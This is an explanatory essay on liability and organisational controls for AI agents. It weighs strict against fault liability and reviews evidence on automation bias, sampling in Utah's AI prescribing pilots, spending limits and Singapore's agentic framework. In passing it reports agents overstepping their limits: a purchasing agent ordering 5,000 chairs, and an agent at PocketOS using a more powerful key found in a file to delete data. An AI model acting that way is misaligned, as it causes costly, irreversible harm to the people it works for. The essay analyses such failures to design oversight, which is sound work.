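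Insurance could cover the difference, but it has become less dependable. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use new standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. Verisk, which drafts such wording for the industry, offers one version that excludes bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, and another that excludes only claims such as defamation. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so a deployer has to read its own renewal papers to see whether its policy includes one.

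These exclusions wouldn't change the outcome for the chairs, because general liability insurance doesn't pay for a bad bargain. They would matter if the shop's agent told a customer that a shelf could hold 80 kilograms when the limit was 30, and the shelf fell on someone. A business that had been insured against such an injury for decades might not be covered because a model had written the advice. Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI errors, but a small shop may not be able to buy one at a reasonable price.

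### Should liability depend on fault?

Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Keepers of wild animals have long been liable on this basis, even though they can't predict when an animal will attack. Matthias's gap is a weak objection to strict liability, because holding keepers liable in this way doesn't imply that they are to blame.

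The best argument for strict liability comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence law encourages people to be careful, but not to consider whether the activity is worth doing at all. Suppose an agent saves a company €3,000 a year but, even with every reasonable safeguard, causes outsiders an average of €5,000 in damage. Under negligence law, a company with those safeguards in place owes nothing, so it keeps the agent running at a net cost to society of €2,000 a year. If it had to pay for the damage, it would switch the agent off or make it safer. Strict liability also spares victims from proving what went wrong inside someone else's system, which even researchers with complete logs often can't do.

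The best argument for fault-based liability is that under strict liability, a company would pay for the harm its agent does but couldn't charge for all of the good. A free assistant that helps people fill in tax forms may prevent ten mistakes for every one it causes. If its provider had to pay for that one while earning nothing from the ten, it might well close the service, and people would go back to making more mistakes. Strict liability also offers less to someone who wants accountability as well as money, because a company that is liable anyway can pay without explaining anything. Under a fault rule, the court has to ask what the company knew and what it did about it.

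Strict liability need not make victims careless, because many strict liability rules reduce the compensation of claimants who failed to protect themselves. Under such a rule, the chair supplier could receive less because it could have prevented the whole loss with one telephone call.

The case for strict liability is strongest when an agent harms an outsider who has no contract with anyone involved, couldn't have prevented the harm and can't see the logs. Services Australia was close to that position, apart from the flaw in its own portal. Fault and contract seem adequate between a shop and its software supplier, who can agree on limits and prices in advance, provided the liability caps leave enough to be worth suing for. An outsider's best first claim would be against the deployer, which is usually the easiest company to identify. But strict liability compensates nobody if the deployer is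 insolvent and its insurer has excluded AI, so legislators who adopt it would probably have to make insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars.

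## Which controls let an organisation answer for its AI systems?

Controls reduce the number of costly mistakes that a company may have to pay for when it uses an AI system. Where liability depends on fault, they are also most of the company's defence, because a court will ask what precautions it took. A control can prevent an error, catch it before it takes effect, limit the damage or repair it afterwards. Most controls work for only some failures. For example, a backup can restore a deleted database but can't make a leaked formula secret again.

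### Preventing errors

The usual way to prevent false statements is retrieval, in which software searches a trusted collection, such as the furniture shop's own policies, and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The model then doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. Supplying the right profiles prevented most of the errors in answers to Hu and colleagues' questions about similar scientists.

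In practice, the searches that supply text to a model often return the wrong passages. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), medical experts judged only 22% of the top 16 passages relevant to the question. Retrieval made the answers of the two models tested up to 6% less factual, though filtering out irrelevant passages helped.

Legal research tools are a well-known test of retrieval. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 questions to LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products that search legal databases. The products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, against 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Answers that cited a source that didn't support them were also counted as hallucinations. In October 2025 the testing firm Vals AI reported that three other legal tools and ChatGPT were all about 80% accurate, compared with 71% for lawyers working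 without AI. The two studies tested different products and scored them differently, so they don't show how much the tools improved. Both are also old for late 2026, and a law firm choosing a tool now would learn more by trying it on 100 of its own past questions.

To prevent disclosures, a company first has to know which information is confidential. Data classification means labelling files, for instance as public, internal or secret, so that software can refuse to pass secret ones to an AI system. It fails when old files have no label or staff choose the wrong one. Approved accounts are meant to protect what employees type into chatbots. The company buys a service whose terms forbid training on its data and blocks other chatbots on its devices. Employees can still use those chatbots on their own phones, and are more likely to if the approved tool is much worse than the one they have at home.

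The most useful preventive control for agents is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its task requires. The shop could issue its complaints agent a credential that opens one customer's file and expires when the complaint closes. Unlike a written instruction, that limit does not depend on the model following it.

Each agent should also have its own credential. If five agents share one, the logs can't show which of them deleted a file, and the shop can't cut off the faulty agent without stopping the other four. Separate credentials achieve little if an agent can find a more powerful key in a file it reads, as happened at PocketOS. Least privilege also doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it needs, as when the purchasing agent, which needed permission to order chairs, ordered 5,000 of them.

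### What software can check

Software can check whether a cited work exists, search it for any quoted words, and compare the cited passage with the claim. The first two checks are ordinary database searches. A library catalogue search would have exposed the books that Deloitte's report wrongly attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford. The third check needs a judgement about meaning, usually by another model, which will sometimes be wrong, but only this check would catch a real case cited for a point the judges never decided.

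Filters check messages for confidential information before they are sent. The simplest filters search for patterns such as card numbers or for passages copied from labelled documents. These miss paraphrases, so some filters use a model to judge the content. Such models also make mistakes, as did the one that judged disclosures in Fu and colleagues' office tests.

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when leaks are rare. Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 contain secrets. A filter that catches 90% of the secrets and wrongly stops 1% of the other messages will raise about 109 alarms, all of which somebody has to read, and only 9 of them will be real.

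### Do human reviewers notice errors?

People tend to adopt automated advice without checking it independently, which researchers call automation bias. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributes it to how people divide their attention. In 2012 Goddard and colleagues pooled studies of clinical software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

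In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct scores when the suggestion was right | Correct scores when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
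| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group scored fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

Explanations and training haven't solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, all 44 physicians had taken a course on using AI. Those who received chatbot advice with errors planted in half the cases scored about 73%, while those who received correct advice scored about 85%.

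Other studies report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated what share of the cells in a sample were cancerous, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. These changes corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change that rate but seemed to make the errors larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which 0.2% of observations met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

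The low figures are shares of all cases, including those the AI got right, so they are compatible with the radiologists' results. If a model errs in 5% of cases and reviewers accept 60% of its errors, the accepted errors make up only 3% of all cases, even though the reviewers miss most of the errors. A company relying on human review should therefore measure the share of the AI's errors that its reviewers catch.

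That share may fall as the AI improves. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security systems counter this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. A company could likewise plant known errors in its review queue, measure how many reviewers catch, and show a court the result. It would need to ensure that no planted error could take effect.

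Adding a person to a strong model doesn't guarantee better answers. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, though GPT-4 alone did very well. In a 2026 trial, AI help did improve physicians' diagnoses, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone. An organisation may still reasonably want a human to approve decisions so that someone can explain and stop them, but the reviewer needs enough time and authority to refuse.

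### Four hundred changes a day

Suppose an agent makes 400 changes a day to the furniture shop's catalogue, and checking one properly takes two minutes. Checking them all takes 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours. If a reviewer has $H$ minutes, there are $N$ changes that take $m$ minutes each, and the reviewer notices a share $d$ of the errors in the changes examined, the share of all errors caught is

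$$d \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{H}{N m}\right).$$

An employee with six hours a day for this work can check 180 of the day's 400 changes, or 45%. If the employee spots 80% of the errors in those changes, they catch 36% of all errors. If 1% of all changes are wrong, two or three errors go undetected on an average day.

The employee could look at all 400 by spending 54 seconds on each. But if rushing halves the detection rate to 40%, the review catches only slightly more errors than before. The shop's records would show that a human had approved every change, which could mislead an auditor and would make the employee easy to blame.

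A better plan is to spend the time on changes where an error would do the most harm. If 40 of the 400 changes are hard to reverse, such as discontinuing a product with open orders, the employee can give each nine minutes. That is long enough to open the supplier's original email and see that only the blue sofa is being discontinued. Automatic checks and a small random sample can cover the rest. Extra approvals like those Amazon introduced after its March outages use up the same limited hours, so they also need a rule for which changes can go through without approval.

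### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing how far a company can reduce review of decisions that affect patients. Bruce (2026) reported on 5 October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state had approved a pilot by Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces, and the AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan for oversight.

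| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

(Becker's, which published Bruce's report, described the final samples as weekly. The state's own rules also make them monthly.)

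To reach the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. These conditions are sensible, but 100 patients are too few to establish much. An AI that physicians would agree with only 93% of the time in the long run would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%. If there are still none after 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6%.

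In the third stage, how well sampling detects errors depends on how many prescriptions the AI writes. The next table assumes that it writes 1,000 a month, so a physician reviews 100, and that the physician recognises every error in them.

| True error rate | Wrong prescriptions a month | Chance that one month's sample includes an error | Chance over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 99% | almost 100% |
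| 1% | 10 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 1% | 11% |

The samples would therefore reveal a badly malfunctioning system within a month, but could easily go a year without revealing an error that harms one patient in 1,000. That may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but would be much harder to accept for heart medicines. Sampling also gives an individual patient little protection, since nobody checks nine out of ten prescriptions unless someone reports a problem.

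According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. This return to full review is the best safeguard in Utah's rules, but it depends on someone noticing a harm and connecting it to the treatment, so a prescription that fails to help may never trigger it.

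An older Utah pilot shows why agreement rates need careful reading. Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has handled prescription renewals for about 190 medicines. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. The often-quoted 97% is the share of renewals that at least one physician approved. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun its own review.

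Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data for January to September that Utah journalists obtained. Of 2,317 requests, the AI completed fewer than 600, and in 13 reviewed renewals both physicians disagreed with the AI over safety. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2%. The state's review relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

Reviewers can also miss an error because they lack the information they need. Some of the medicines require blood tests, and researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that Doctronic's system can access the results. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The physicians behind the 97% figure judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with the AI and still be wrong about the patient.

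Utah corrected one weakness in the pilot's design. Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each medicine on its list. It must now complete 250 in each group of medicines before lighter review. The state's medical licensing board had called for the pilot's suspension in April, complaining that it learned of the pilot only after the system was live.

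Every prescription in these pilots carries the name of a licensed physician, so patients have a person to complain about. In Nolla's third stage, though, that physician may never have seen the prescription. Unless the physician can change or stop the system, they risk becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for its errors. The Utah Office of AI Policy states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms. According to the *JAMA* paper, Doctronic's terms deny a physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. The company carries malpractice insurance, but such terms could make it hard for a patient to collect.

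### Limiting what one error can cost

Some errors will get past every check, so a company also needs to limit the damage a single error can do. The simplest way is a spending limit. If the supplier's website or the shop's bank rejects any order above €10,000, the agent can't buy €400,000 worth of chairs in one order, but it can still place fifty orders for €8,000 each. A daily limit prevents this and lets the shop calculate the most it could lose, which is the limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices. With a daily limit of €10,000 and nobody watching from Friday to Sunday, that is €30,000.

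Requiring an employee to confirm irreversible steps combines a limit with human review, and has the same weakness. If the agent asks permission 100 times a day, the employee will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. The wording of the request matters too. "Approve order?" would probably not have helped Nadia, but "Buy 5,000 chairs for €400,000?" would have been hard to miss. The surrounding software should take those figures from the order itself, because an agent that had misread the form might summarise it as an order for 100 chairs.

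In a staged release, a new agent handles a few cases before it handles the rest. The shop might let its catalogue agent change ten products for a week, and then 100. In the first week, a fault that affects every product would spoil ten entries rather than thousands. Staged release works less well for faults that take a long time to show, or that arise only in rare cases the first ten products don't include. A company should repeat the early stages when the developer updates the model, since results for the old version may not apply to the new one.

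### Repairing the damage

Backups protect against deletion only if the agent can't delete them too. That means keeping them in a separate account, with a credential no agent holds, and preferably in storage that blocks deletion for a fixed period. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as its data. Backing up nightly limits the loss to a day's work. The only good evidence that the backups work is a test restore every few months.

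A delay costs less than a backup and often works better. A 48-hour delay would have made the PocketOS deletion a minor incident. The shop could hold its agents' emails for ten minutes, or wait until the next morning before cancelling orders. This would slow its service, which is easier to justify for 60 cancellations than for a reply about sofa colours.

False statements and disclosures are harder to repair. If a chatbot has misquoted a shop's refund policy for a week, the shop can fix the chatbot in an hour, but it also has to search past conversations to find the customers who received the wrong answer. A company can cancel a leaked password, but if a formula or address leaks, it can only warn the people affected and ask the recipient to delete the material. Companies should put most of their effort into preventing disclosures, because later controls can recover so little.

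### How Singapore assigns the work

These controls need people to run them. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA launched on 22 January 2026, is the first government framework devoted to agents. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists its four steps: assess the risks and limit the agent's powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users.

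Inside an organisation, the framework divides the duties among four groups. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, security staff protect them, and users follow the rules. In the furniture shop's case, management would decide whether an agent may buy stock. Whoever set up the agent would choose the spending limit, and Nadia would learn what the agent could do before she typed her request. In a small shop the owner may hold most of these roles, which leaves nobody independent to check the choices.

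The framework also recommends linking each agent's identity to a supervising person or department, according to CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. An investigator then knows whom to contact first. The framework calls for human approval of irreversible actions such as payments, as Fintech News Singapore reports. More unusually, the framework advises organisations to audit whether their human approvals work, and it lists automation bias as a risk.

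Compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework leaves the division of losses to contracts. It doesn't specify how many errors a reviewer must catch or how many cases a sample must include. At the launch, IMDA still planned to publish guidelines on testing agents. An organisation that doesn't set its own review thresholds can follow the advice on human approval and still have a reviewer spending 54 seconds on each of 400 changes.
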